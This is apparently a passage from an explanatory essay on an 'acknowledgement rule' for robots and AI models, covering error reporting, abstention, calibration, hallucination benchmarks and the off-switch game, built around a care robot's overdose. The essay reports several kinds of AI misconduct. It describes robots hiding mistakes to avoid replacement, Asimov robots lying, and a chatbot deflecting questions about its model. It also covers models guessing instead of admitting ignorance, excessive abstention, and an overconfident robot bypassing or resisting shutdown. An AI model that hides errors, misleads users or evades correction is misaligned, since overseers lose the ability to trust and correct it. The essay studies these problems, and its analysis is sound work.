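If the owner, worried about inspectors, orders the robot never to discuss medication errors, the Second Law forbids it to volunteer a mistake that it considers harmless. If a nurse then asks about the dose, the robot has two conflicting orders and no rule for choosing between them.

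Asimov's robots keep secrets under orders too. In "Little Lost Robot", the modified robots at a research station are under orders never to tell unauthorised people about the change to their First Law. When a physicist angrily tells one of them to get lost, it hides among 62 ordinary robots of the same type. The general in charge questions all 63, and every one denies having worked at the station. Nothing in the Three Laws prevents a robot from knowingly lying, although Powell insists in "Catch That Rabbit" that robots can't.

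The most worrying case is when the robot thinks the overdose is harmless. It has just misread a chart, so it may be wrong about this too. The nurse may know something it doesn't, such as that the resident started taking another drug yesterday and that the two are dangerous together. A report would therefore be most useful in this case, even though the robot sees no need to make one.

### What is missing, and how much foresight could supply

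To handle the overdose well, the robot would need to do five things that the laws never mention. It would have to look for its own mistakes, by counting the tablets even when nothing seemed wrong. It would have to say how sure it was, since a doctor needs to know if the count might be off. It would have to report the mistake without being asked and repair what it could, including the chart, which still shows 5 mg and could mislead whoever sets the next dose. It would also have to accept correction, and read the next chart properly after the nurse pointed out the decimal point.

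A defender of Asimov could reply that all five follow from the First Law if the robot looks far enough ahead, because a harmless mistake today may reveal a fault that will hurt somebody later. This reply is strong. Suppose the robot gives 200 doses a day and misreads one chart in 10,000, and one misreading in 20 causes a serious injury. It will misread a chart about every 50 days and seriously injure somebody about every 1,000 days, so a thousand such robots will seriously injure about one person a day. A robot that understood this would report even a harmless overdose, against its owner's orders if necessary, so that somebody could fix the fault in all of them. For the same reason, it would check its work, admit its doubts, correct the chart and listen to the nurse.

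This argument works for a robot that knows those figures. But people would learn a robot's error rate mainly from reports of its errors, and the argument is supposed to produce those reports. The robot also has to take account of very small risks. The chance that a resident's next dose will seriously injure her is one in 200,000, or five in a million. A robot that ignored risks below ten in a million, like the one fetching coffee earlier, would treat this as zero. And foresight would not much help a robot as certain as Cutie, because it would base its predictions on the same false belief.

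The robot would also have to predict what people would do with its report. They might fix the fault, or they might stop trusting the robot and give its work to an exhausted night nurse who makes more mistakes. If it expected to be replaced this way, the First Law would give it a reason to keep quiet. According to Calvin, the Machines, which look further ahead than any other robots in *I, Robot*, tell Byerley nothing for the same kind of reason.

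## The proposed rule on acknowledging error

An additional law could require the care robot to report the overdose whether or not it expected the report to prevent harm. No such law has a standard wording or a recognised author. But parts of the idea appear in a few of the many laws people have added to Asimov's, in an older theory of moral duties, and in the rules that one AI company writes for its models.

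### Other added laws

In *Icarus's Way* (1974), a novel by the Bulgarian writer Lyuben Dilov, a Fourth Law requires a robot to identify itself as a robot in all cases. Dilov explains that designers had been making robots too humanlike, which led to misunderstandings. Another Bulgarian writer, Nikola Kesarovski, added in "The Fifth Law of Robotics" (1983) that a robot must know that it is a robot. In his story, a humanlike robot hugs somebody to death because it hasn't realised it is a robot.

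Kesarovski's law concerns a kind of error, a robot's false belief about itself. But a robot can't come to know something just because a law requires it, and a robot that thinks it is human will also think the law applies only to others. An acknowledgement rule has the same weakness, because a robot can't report a mistake it hasn't noticed.

Some of the other laws in fiction have nothing to do with error. SF Encyclopedia mentions Tong Enzheng's law that a robot may not fall in love, and Harry Harrison's law that a robot must reproduce unless this conflicts with the first three laws.

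Laws proposed for real machines come closer. In the April 2025 issue of IEEE Spectrum, Dariusz Jemielniak, a professor at Kozminski University in Poland, proposed a Fourth Law that forbids a robot or AI to deceive people by impersonating a human. He worried about scam calls in familiar voices and faked videos, including one of him speaking fluent Spanish, which he had only begun to learn. But a robot that identifies itself as a machine can still give the wrong dose. Andra Keay, who runs an industry group for robotics companies, asks more broadly that robots be truthful. Even that doesn't cover the overdose at first, because a robot that sincerely says it gave 5 mg is mistaken rather than lying.

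Two proposals deal with failure directly. In 2016 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, wrote that AI must be accountable so that people can undo unintended harm. This leaves repair to people, who can't undo harm they don't know about. In *3 Laws of Robotics*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks holds that robots must not take away people's agency, "particularly when the robots are failing, as inevitably they will at times". Under his law, a robot that stalls in a doorway should presumably let people push it aside, but it wouldn't have to tell anyone what went wrong.

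### Ross's duties of fidelity and reparation

The British philosopher W. D. Ross provided a better basis for the rule in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed seven basic duties, which he called prima facie duties: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not harming others. Each counts in favour of an action and settles the matter unless a weightier duty counts against it. Ross gave no formula for weighing them and left that to judgement.

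Fidelity covers promises, and Ross thought it also covered truthfulness, because anyone who enters a conversation implicitly undertakes not to lie. Reparation is the duty to make up for a wrong one has done. Both duties depend on what somebody has already done rather than on what will happen next, so fidelity can apply to the overdose even when the care robot foresees no harm. The chart records a dose of 5 mg because the robot believed it had given one, and the nurses rely on that record. Once the robot learns that the record is false, fidelity gives it a reason to say so.

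Reparation fits the case less well. Ross tied it to wrongful acts, and a robot that misreads a decimal point through a smudged lens may not have acted wrongfully. A rule for machines can avoid this question by requiring repair after any mistake, whether or not anyone is to blame. People often hold themselves to a similar standard. Someone who accidentally knocks over a stranger's drink will usually offer to buy another.

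Ross also thought that a duty does not vanish when a weightier one overrides it. Somebody who misses an appointment to help accident victims has done the right thing, but still owes something to the person they were supposed to meet. A rule on error should work the same way. If the resident stops breathing just as the robot is about to report the overdose, the robot should help her first and report it afterwards.

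The Andersons, who imagined the care robot EthEl, took their approach of weighing duties from Ross. With the computer scientist Chris Armen, they wrote a program called W.D., after his initials. For each possible action, a person rates how far it satisfies or violates each of the seven duties, on a scale from −2 to 2. The program multiplies each rating *r* by a weight *w* for that duty, and recommends the action with the highest total:

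total for action *a* = *w*₁*r*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*r*₂(*a*) + … + *w*₇*r*₇(*a*)

Suppose that reporting the overdose scores 2 on fidelity, 2 on reparation and −1 on avoiding harm, because it will upset the resident's daughter, and that keeping quiet scores −2, −2 and 1 on the same three duties. These ratings are invented. If fidelity and reparation each have a weight of 1 and avoiding harm has a weight of *w*, reporting totals 4 − *w* and keeping quiet totals *w* − 4, so the program recommends reporting as long as *w* is less than 4. Under a strict First Law, the robot would have to keep quiet if the daughter's upset counted as harm at all.

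But W.D. only does the arithmetic. A person has to notice that there is something to repair and enter a number for it. The Andersons' later programs learned how to balance duties from cases that ethicists had already decided. One of them ran on a Nao robot that could bring a patient medicine, remind her to take it and email a supervisor if necessary. The program used Ross's method to weigh doing good, avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. None of these depends on the robot's own past mistakes, and the program did not include Ross's duty of reparation.

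### Written rules for AI models

Some robot constitutions contain related rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* includes one with 64 entries, which a language model derived from science fiction. Under the fifth, a robot must have a safety protocol before taking any potentially dangerous action, and must request one or avoid acting if there isn't one. This would stop a care robot from giving tablets to a resident who had no chart, but it would not have prevented the overdose, because the robot had a chart and thought it had read it correctly.

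The judges in SciFi-Benchmark also approved of machines that question their own conclusions. One question is about Skynet, the defence computer in *The Terminator*, which has decided that its creators are the greatest threat to stability and is preparing a nuclear strike. (The language model that wrote the question got Skynet's motive wrong, as Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge.) In one approved answer, Skynet reviews its data and asks human experts to check its conclusions. In another approved answer, a machine that could turn everyone into paperclips stops and asks its creators for clarification. Both machines consult people before they act, which is different from admitting an error afterwards. The researchers intend their generated constitutions only for research, not for robots that need safety guarantees.

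OpenAI's rules go further, and they cover models that hundreds of millions of people use. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) distinguishes misunderstanding a task from "execution errors", where a model understands the task but makes a mistake carrying it out. The first example of an execution error is giving an incorrect dose of medication.

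The same edition, under the heading "Do not lie", tells the model to be forthright about its knowledge, confidence and actions, especially anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential. Deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding counts as lying by omission. So a model that knew it had caused an overdose and kept quiet would break the rule, even if nobody had asked.

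The passage has a stronger requirement for a model that acts against the spec's "chain of command", the order of authority among its instructions. The model must stop immediately and alert a human. It is less clear whether this covers honest mistakes. A model that misreads a chart while trying to follow its instructions has failed to carry them out, but it hasn't chosen to disobey anyone.

Another passage, on repair, says that before taking a step it can't reverse, the model should try to limit the damage if the plan fails, for example by making a backup or recording what it has done and how to undo it. When a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it might offer to archive them instead. But the model must stay within the scope of the task, even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. A care robot under these rules could correct the chart if it had permission to edit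 it, but would have to ask before giving an antidote.

OpenAI gives these duties different ranks. Nobody can override a "root" instruction, such as the one about side effects. The section on lying is at "user" level, so a user or a developer who builds a product on the model can override it with an explicit instruction. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's commentary on the February 2025 edition, lists the instruction to express uncertainty as a "guideline", the lowest level, which even the context of a conversation can override.

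One of OpenAI's examples shows what the lower ranks allow. A company has built a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want users to know, so it tells Fred to deflect or say it doesn't know. When a user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, the answer OpenAI marks as compliant begins "I'm not sure". Herbie also used false modesty to hide what it knew. OpenAI warns that a company that misleads people this way may be violating its usage policies, but those policies apply to the company, and the model may still give that answer.

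The spec also forbids models to pursue self-preservation as a goal, which removes the reason the Third Law gives a robot to hide its mistakes. It forbids whistleblowing too, so although a model can admit a mistake to the people it works for, it presumably shouldn't bypass them and report it to an inspector.

All this describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company acknowledges that they do not yet fully do so. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later revision of the spec, in August 2026, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

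### Four duties in one rule

In Asimov's style, the acknowledgement rule might run: "A robot must admit what it does not know, report and correct its mistakes, and accept correction." No author has published it in this form. It is a reconstruction, and it contains four duties that need more exact wording:

1. **State ignorance.** A robot must say when it does not know something that matters to its task. It must not claim to know more, or less, than it does.
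2. **Report error.** It must make reasonable checks on its own work. When it has good reason to think it has made a mistake, it must tell somebody who can deal with the consequences, as soon as it safely can and without waiting for a question.
3. **Correct error.** It must undo or limit the effects as far as it is able and has permission to, and keep a record of both the mistake and the repair.
4. **Accept correction.** When somebody offers evidence that it is wrong, it must look again. It must let people with authority over the task stop what it is doing, even if it still disagrees.

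These are worth separating because a robot can do one without the others. After the overdose, the robot might quietly move nine tablets from the storeroom into the resident's bottle. The count would come out right, but nobody would know to check on her. Or the robot might report the overdose promptly, but misread the same chart the next morning and report that error too.

The first duty includes the words "or less" because of Herbie and Fred. A rule that only required robots to admit ignorance would not stop them from pretending to be ignorant.

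Under the proposed rule, a mistake is any difference between what the robot did or recorded and what it should have done or recorded, whoever is at fault. If another machine puts the wrong tablets in the cup and the robot delivers them, the robot's record of the dose is false even though it did its own job properly. It should report this when it finds out. This definition also lets the robot report a mistake without first deciding who is to blame, which it may not be able to know.

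The fourth duty separates what the robot believes from what it does. The robot should reread the chart and change its mind if a nurse points to the decimal point, but not if a visitor merely insists that the resident always takes ten tablets. A nurse who is entitled to stop the medication may do so without convincing the robot, and the robot doesn't have to pretend to be convinced.

"Reasonable checks" and "good reason" are vague, and in general they would need judges, as "harm" does. But a manufacturer can make them precise for a particular job. The robot could count the tablets after each round, compare the count with its records and alert the nurse on duty within a minute if they differed. An inspector could test this by removing a tablet and timing the alert. The robot wouldn't have to predict whether anyone would come to harm, so this part of the rule is easier to turn into a safety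 specification than the First Law.

### Where the rule should rank

Suppose the robot has discovered the overdose and, rightly or wrongly, expects it to do no harm. Whether the robot reports it then depends on the rule's priority. The table shows what happens under strict priority when there is one reason to keep quiet.

| Rank of the rule | The owner has ordered silence | The report will distress someone | The owner will scrap the robot |
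|---|---|---|---|
| Above the First Law | Reports | Reports | Reports |
| Between the First and Second | Reports | Silent, if distress counts as harm | Reports |
| Between the Second and Third | Silent | Silent, if distress counts as harm | Reports |
| Below the Third | Silent | Silent, if distress counts as harm | Silent |

If the rule ranks **above the First Law**, the robot has to admit its mistake even when the admission injures somebody. Suppose the only nurse on duty is lifting a frail man out of the bath, and an alarm about the tablets could make her drop him. The phrase "as soon as it safely can" would let the robot wait, but then safety would limit the rule, and the rule would no longer rank above the First Law. Without that phrase, the robot has to interrupt her. It might also never do any other work. Another recount would always make an unreported mistake slightly less likely,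 so a robot that put this rule first would go on counting tablets while the residents waited for them. Bostrom's objection to a First Law that minimises every risk applies here too.

**If the rule ranks between the First and Second Laws**, the robot reports the overdose even if its owner has ordered it to keep quiet. The owner can still tell it to report to the head nurse rather than to visitors, because the robot can follow both that order and the rule. This seems the best place for a duty to report. But the First Law can still override the rule, so Herbie could go on lying to spare people's feelings.

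Reporting to the nurse instead of the daughter would avoid most of the distress. But a robot would still have a reason to hide its mistake if it expected people to lose trust in it and give its work to an exhausted human. The rule could remove that reason by forbidding the robot to count as harm anything people decide to do because they have learned the truth. The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" would then have had to explain themselves to Byerley. This would sometimes make a robot report a mistake even when it correctly foresaw that the residents would get worse care as a result. But the robot making that forecast has just made a mistake, and the people who read the report can judge for themselves whether the night nurse is too tired.

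If the rule ranks **between the Second and Third Laws**, an owner can order the robot not to report its mistakes. Without such an order, the robot must report a harmless mistake even if it expects to be scrapped as a result. But an owner is most likely to give that order when there is something to hide.

The Second Law, read literally, lets anyone else give the order too, including a technician who mislabelled the bottle. But in a recording played in the podcast *The Laws Of Robotics* (Bartneck, 2021), Asimov puts it more narrowly, saying that a robot must obey orders from "qualified personnel". That would exclude a visitor, but probably not the technician and certainly not the owner. OpenAI gives its rule against lying roughly this rank, since a developer's explicit instruction can override it.

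**Below the Third Law**, the rule would apply only when honesty cost the robot nothing.

But the four duties don't have to share a rank. Stating ignorance and reporting errors fit between the First and Second Laws, so that no owner can forbid them. Correcting errors fits better below the Second, because people sometimes have good reason to order a robot to leave things alone. After an overdose, for instance, a nurse may want nobody to touch the bottle until she has counted the tablets.

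The duty to accept correction is harder to rank. If the robot is convinced that the resident will suffer on less than 50 mg, the First Law requires it to ignore the nurse, so at least part of the duty has to rank above the First Law. When a person with authority over the medication tells the robot to stop giving tablets, it must stop, even if it is sure she is wrong. A reliable off switch needs the same kind of exception. The exception should cover only orders to stop, because a general power to overrule the First Law would let the same person order the robot to give the overdose again.

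## Admitting ignorance: abstaining, asking and deferring

A robot can fulfil a duty to state its ignorance only if it can tell when it doesn't know something. This is easy when a prescription chart is blank, but harder when the chart is smudged. The robot will still have a best reading of the smudged dose, so it needs an estimate of how likely that reading is to be right, and a rule for when the estimate is too low to act on.

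### Measuring confidence

Calibration is the match between how confident someone says they are and how often they are right. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability she gives.

To measure a robot's calibration, an inspector groups its answers by how confident it was and checks how many in each group were right. Suppose a care robot reads 1,000 charts, with these invented results:

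| Stated confidence | Charts | Read correctly | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 98% | 1 point |
| 90% | 150 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 50 | 60% | 0 points |

The expected calibration error is the average of the gaps, weighted by the size of each group, which here is 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.3 points. The robot is well calibrated overall, but people shouldn't trust it when it says 90%.

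Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A forecaster who gave the yearly average chance of rain every day would be well calibrated, but her forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the more extreme case of a model that gets every answer wrong, with 0% confidence each time, and so has no calibration error. Besides being well calibrated, a robot needs to be more confident about the charts it has read correctly than about those it has misread.

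A developer can get a confidence figure from a language model by asking for one, or by asking the same question twice and checking whether the answers agree. The developer can also show the model its own answer in a fresh conversation, ask whether it is correct, and read off the probability the model gives to "yes". Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that this last figure isn't a probability of being correct until somebody has adjusted it using questions with known answers.

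A model can also make up an answer when a question contains a familiar name. According to Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026), researchers at Anthropic found a circuit in one model that produces "I don't know" by default. A familiar name can switch this circuit off even when the model lacks the requested fact, and the model then makes something up.

### When to abstain

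Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs *c* points and abstaining earns nothing. If the probability of being right is *p*, answering earns on average:

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

This is greater than zero, and so better than abstaining, when:

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the machine should answer only if it is more than 50% confident. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess with a chance of being right is worth making.

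For a care robot, a wrong dose might be 999 times as bad as a right one is good, which would put the threshold at 99.9%. The robot in the table would then have to query every chart, because it is never more than 99% confident. But questions take up a nurse's time. If the robot loses *a* points for each question, it should act when *p* is greater than (*c* − *a*)/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 9 for a wrong dose and a deduction of 1 for asking, the threshold falls from 90% to 80%.

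The formula doesn't determine what the penalty should be. Kalai and colleagues note that making up the meaning of an acronym does less damage than making up the capacity of a lift. OpenAI's Model Spec, as they read it, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking implies only that the penalty is greater than zero, so the threshold could be almost anything.

### Why language models guess

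Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, describes asking a model for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues blame hallucinations on how developers train and score models.

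A model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of examples. Kalai and colleagues argue that this produces some false statements even if every example is true:

1. A model that produces only valid statements could also be used to sort valid statements from invalid ones.
2. Sorting is the easier task. Apart from some correction terms, a model's rate of false statements is at least twice its error rate at sorting.
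3. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to sort correct spellings from incorrect ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't seen.
4. A method due to Alan Turing estimates how often unseen facts will come up. It is roughly the share of the examples that appear exactly once.
5. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

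The result extends a theorem from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). "Calibrated" here describes how well the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text match the text it learned from, not how accurately it states its confidence. The theorem is therefore compatible with a rule about admitting ignorance. A chatbot can say "I don't know" much more often than the phrase appears in its training text and still state its confidence accurately. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that never hallucinates because it answers from a fixed list of questions, does sums on a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else.

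Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues think that some remain because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. This is the zero-penalty case, in which guessing is always the better strategy. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but might still rank "I don't know" below an answer that contains errors.

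OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The table's last column deducts one point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

When only right answers count, o4-mini scores higher than the other model, although it was wrong almost three times as often. Deducting more than about 0.04 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

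The 2026 paper tests whether the way models are scored can discourage a fix for wrong answers. Four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. This cut the number of wrong answers, but it also lowered accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error carried a one-point penalty. A company that chose between the two versions by accuracy would therefore reject the one that abstains, even though it is more honest.

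It is harder to say how much of the guessing comes from accuracy scoring. The experiment shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but not that companies have rejected honest models because of them. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on half the questions, even though accuracy scores still dominated the rankings. Three of the four researchers have worked for OpenAI, and they partly blame the way the whole field scores models.

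In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, a reply published in Live Science, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield accepts the mathematics but doubts that companies will act on it. He argues that people want confident answers and that a model uses more computing power when it estimates its confidence than when it guesses. He thinks hallucinations will persist until those incentives change. His argument is about consumer chatbots, though, and a care home that has to answer for overdoses has good reason to pay for a few more seconds of computation.

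### Telling a model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can adjust when it guesses. In their experiment, four leading models abstained more in nearly every case as the penalty for wrong answers rose. But with a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

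Moon examined whether abstaining more often means that a model is following the rule. He tested 12 versions of four small open-weight models, telling them to answer only if they were more than 75% likely to be right. On average, they abstained on 20% of the questions. When he added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%.

With that line in place, the models barely responded to the threshold, although they looked very cautious. Raising it from 50% to 90% should have made them abstain more, but their abstention rate fell by less than one percentage point. Without the line, some models declined questions at a low threshold and then answered them at a higher one, which makes no sense if their confidence stayed the same. In one version, such inconsistencies affected 40% of the questions.

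To test whether the models just didn't know how confident to be, Moon gave them the probability that an answer was right and asked only whether to answer or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Moon worked alone and tested small models, so the result may not carry over to the best systems. But it does show that an inspector can't just count how often a robot says "I don't know", and also has to change the stakes and see whether the robot's decisions change with them.

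A developer can have a separate program, rather than the model, apply the rule by comparing the model's confidence with the threshold. Raising the threshold then can't increase the number of answers. Moon tried this, and with a threshold of 50% it beat the instruction to answer or abstain. It worked less well when he adjusted the confidence figures using one set of questions and applied the same adjustment to another. With a threshold of 75%, the separate program did worse than the instruction. A care robot that has learned how far to trust its reading of doctors' handwriting in one home might have to learn again in the next, where the doctors write differently.

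### How often current models admit ignorance

*AA-Omniscience*, a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions. Scores run from −100 to 100. When the test came out in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8 and only three scored above zero. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy. On the newer version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

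Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) takes the 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable. But a model can get a middling score by making mistakes or by declining to answer, and we can work out which from the published figures. Fable got 68% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, and left about 10% unanswered. Carbon got about 59% right and only 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered the rest. When Carbon gave a full answer, it was wrong about 7% of the time, compared with about 24% for Fable.

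Which model is better therefore depends on how bad an error is. The table shows their scores recalculated for different penalties, assuming the penalty would not have changed their answers.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 |

Fable would be the better choice for a pub quiz, and Carbon for reading prescriptions.

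Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer. In September 2026 the lowest rate was 1%, from a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B. A model that knows very little can achieve such a low rate by declining nearly every question. OpenAI similarly points out that a model that knows no Māori can easily say so, whereas one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

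The wording of a question matters too. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked open models about invented concepts. The models treated a concept as real 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. So if a nurse asks a robot for the usual dose of a drug whose name she has misremembered, the robot should first ask itself whether a drug by that name exists.

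The same test found large differences between models, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. But the models that most often declined questions about invented things also tended to decline more questions about real ones. *KGHaluBench* (2026) similarly found that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B showed knowledge of equally many subjects, but Llama abstained more and gave false answers about half as often (30% against 59%). GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of all questions, which raises the separate problem of excessive caution.

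Abstention also can't prevent an error when the model has no indication that its answer may be wrong. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the chatbots were usually right, but they gave correct and outdated answers in the same confident tone. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. A model that learned the old answer from thousands of articles has good reason to be confident in it unless it checks the date.

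### Robots that ask for help

A robot that abstains from acting still leaves somebody without her tablets, so asking a question is usually more useful. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for deciding when to ask. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns confidence scores of unknown reliability into a guarantee.

Suppose a nurse tells the care robot to fetch the white tablets, and there are two bottles of them on the shelf. The robot's language model lists possible plans and gives each a confidence score. The robot keeps every plan whose score passes a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the nurse which bottle she meant.

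The threshold comes from past cases. To be right at least 90% of the time, the manufacturer could:

1. Collect 99 situations in which people have identified the right plan.
2. Record how much confidence the model gave to the right plan in each.
3. Sort these figures from lowest to highest, and use the tenth lowest as the threshold.

If a new situation resembles the old ones, the right plan's figure is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. It falls below the threshold only if it is one of the lowest ten, which happens 10% of the time, so the robot keeps the right plan in at least 90% of situations. With a threshold of 0.15, a robot that gives the two bottles figures of 0.48 and 0.41 keeps both plans and asks. If the figures are 0.93 and 0.04, it fetches the first bottle.

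The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated. If the model often gives the right plan a low confidence score, the threshold is set low, so more plans pass and the robot asks more questions. In simulations and on real robots, KnowNo reached the success rates users had set and needed 10–24% less human help than methods without such a guarantee.

But 90% is far too low for medicine. A target of 99.9% would require at least 999 past cases, and the robot might then ask about nearly everything. The guarantee is also an average over all situations, so a robot could meet it while regularly fetching the wrong tablets for one resident with an unusual prescription. The guarantee assumes that new situations resemble the old ones, which may no longer be true when the home changes its pharmacy. It also assumes that the nurse answers the robot's questions correctly.

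Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't account for errors in what the robot sees or how it moves. This matters for the overdose because a camera could miss the decimal point in "5.0 mg" and give the planner a dose of 50 mg. The planner, which would have asked about the tablets, would then find one clear plan and carry it out without asking about the dose.

Ren and other colleagues later applied the idea to perception in *Explore until Confident* (2024), which uses conformal prediction to help a robot decide when it has looked around a building enough to answer a question about it.

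### Not knowing what people want

A robot can know all the facts and still be wrong about what people want. Asimov's robots never doubt their goals, since the laws are part of their brains. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine's only goal should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that it should learn about them from how people behave. He intends these principles as guidance for the people who design machines, rather than as laws for the machines to look up.

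In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a colleague had already studied how this uncertainty could make a robot accept being switched off. Their model has one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know how good it would be for the human. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

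Suppose the action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.6 and −12 with a probability of 0.4. The average results are:

- **Acting at once:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2
- **Switching itself off:** 0
- **Deferring to a perfect judge:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A human with perfect judgment allows a good action and stops a bad one by switching the robot off, an outcome worth zero, so deferring can never be worse than acting. The robot leaves its off switch alone because the human has information it lacks, and it needs no instinct to obey or fear of punishment.

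Real judges make mistakes. If the human wrongly stops a good action, or wrongly allows a bad one, with probability *e*, then deferring is worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 12 × *e* = 6 − 10.8*e*

This is better than acting at once as long as *e* is below 4.8/10.8, or about 44%, so a nurse only slightly more accurate than a coin toss would still be worth asking.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to cover any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets each side have information that the other lacks. The robot may then do best by avoiding shutdown, even when the human is perfectly rational. A robot with good intentions might do this because it has seen something the human would want to take into account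 but has no way to pass it on.

### Confident in the wrong model

The more certain a robot is, the less it gains by asking. The table uses the same action, worth either +10 or −12, and varies how likely the robot thinks the good outcome is.

| Robot's confidence | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect judge | Deferring pays if the judge's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 6.0 | 44% |
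| 90% | 7.8 | 9.0 | 12% |
| 99% | 9.78 | 9.9 | 1.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never |

This is reasonable if the robot's confidence is accurate. But suppose it is 99% confident when the true figure is 60%, and the nurse makes a mistake 5% of the time. The robot calculates that deferring is worth about 9.4 and acting is worth 9.78, so it acts. In reality, acting is worth 1.2 on average, and deferring would have been worth about 5.5. The robot's overconfidence leads it to bypass the nurse, who could have corrected it.

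Ryan Carey made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), using examples in which programmers make an error in the robot's model of what people value. The robot then has no reason to follow an order to shut down because, according to that model, the order gives it no new information. An essay on the website Arbital, "Problem of fully updated deference", raises a related worry about a robot that keeps learning. Once it has learned all it can from people, it may still be unsure what they want, but asking them will no longer help. It will then act on its best guess, even if they object.

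Better calibration would help. An inspector could compare the robot's confidence with its results and notice, for example, that it was right only 60% of the time when it claimed 99%. But this comparison requires a record of past cases, and a robot may meet its most dangerous situation only once. Asimov's Cutie would not defer to a human in the off-switch game, because it is certain that Earth doesn't exist and would see no value in waiting for an engineer's opinion about it.

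An acknowledgement rule therefore can't rely on the robot's doubts to make it stop. Carey suggests looking for designs that obey a shutdown command as long as one small, checked part works, even if the robot's whole model of human values is wrong. In the care home, that part could be a button that cuts the power to the tablet dispenser, so that the robot couldn't give the resident 50 mg even if it were still convinced she needed it.

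## Reporting and correcting mistakes

Abstaining or asking can prevent some mistakes, but the care robot that read "5.0 mg" as 50 mg detected no reason to ask. After the resident has taken the tablets, the acknowledgement rule requires the robot to detect that something went wrong, work out the cause, tell somebody and repair what it can. These steps need different information, and a robot may not do them all equally well.

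### Checking its own work

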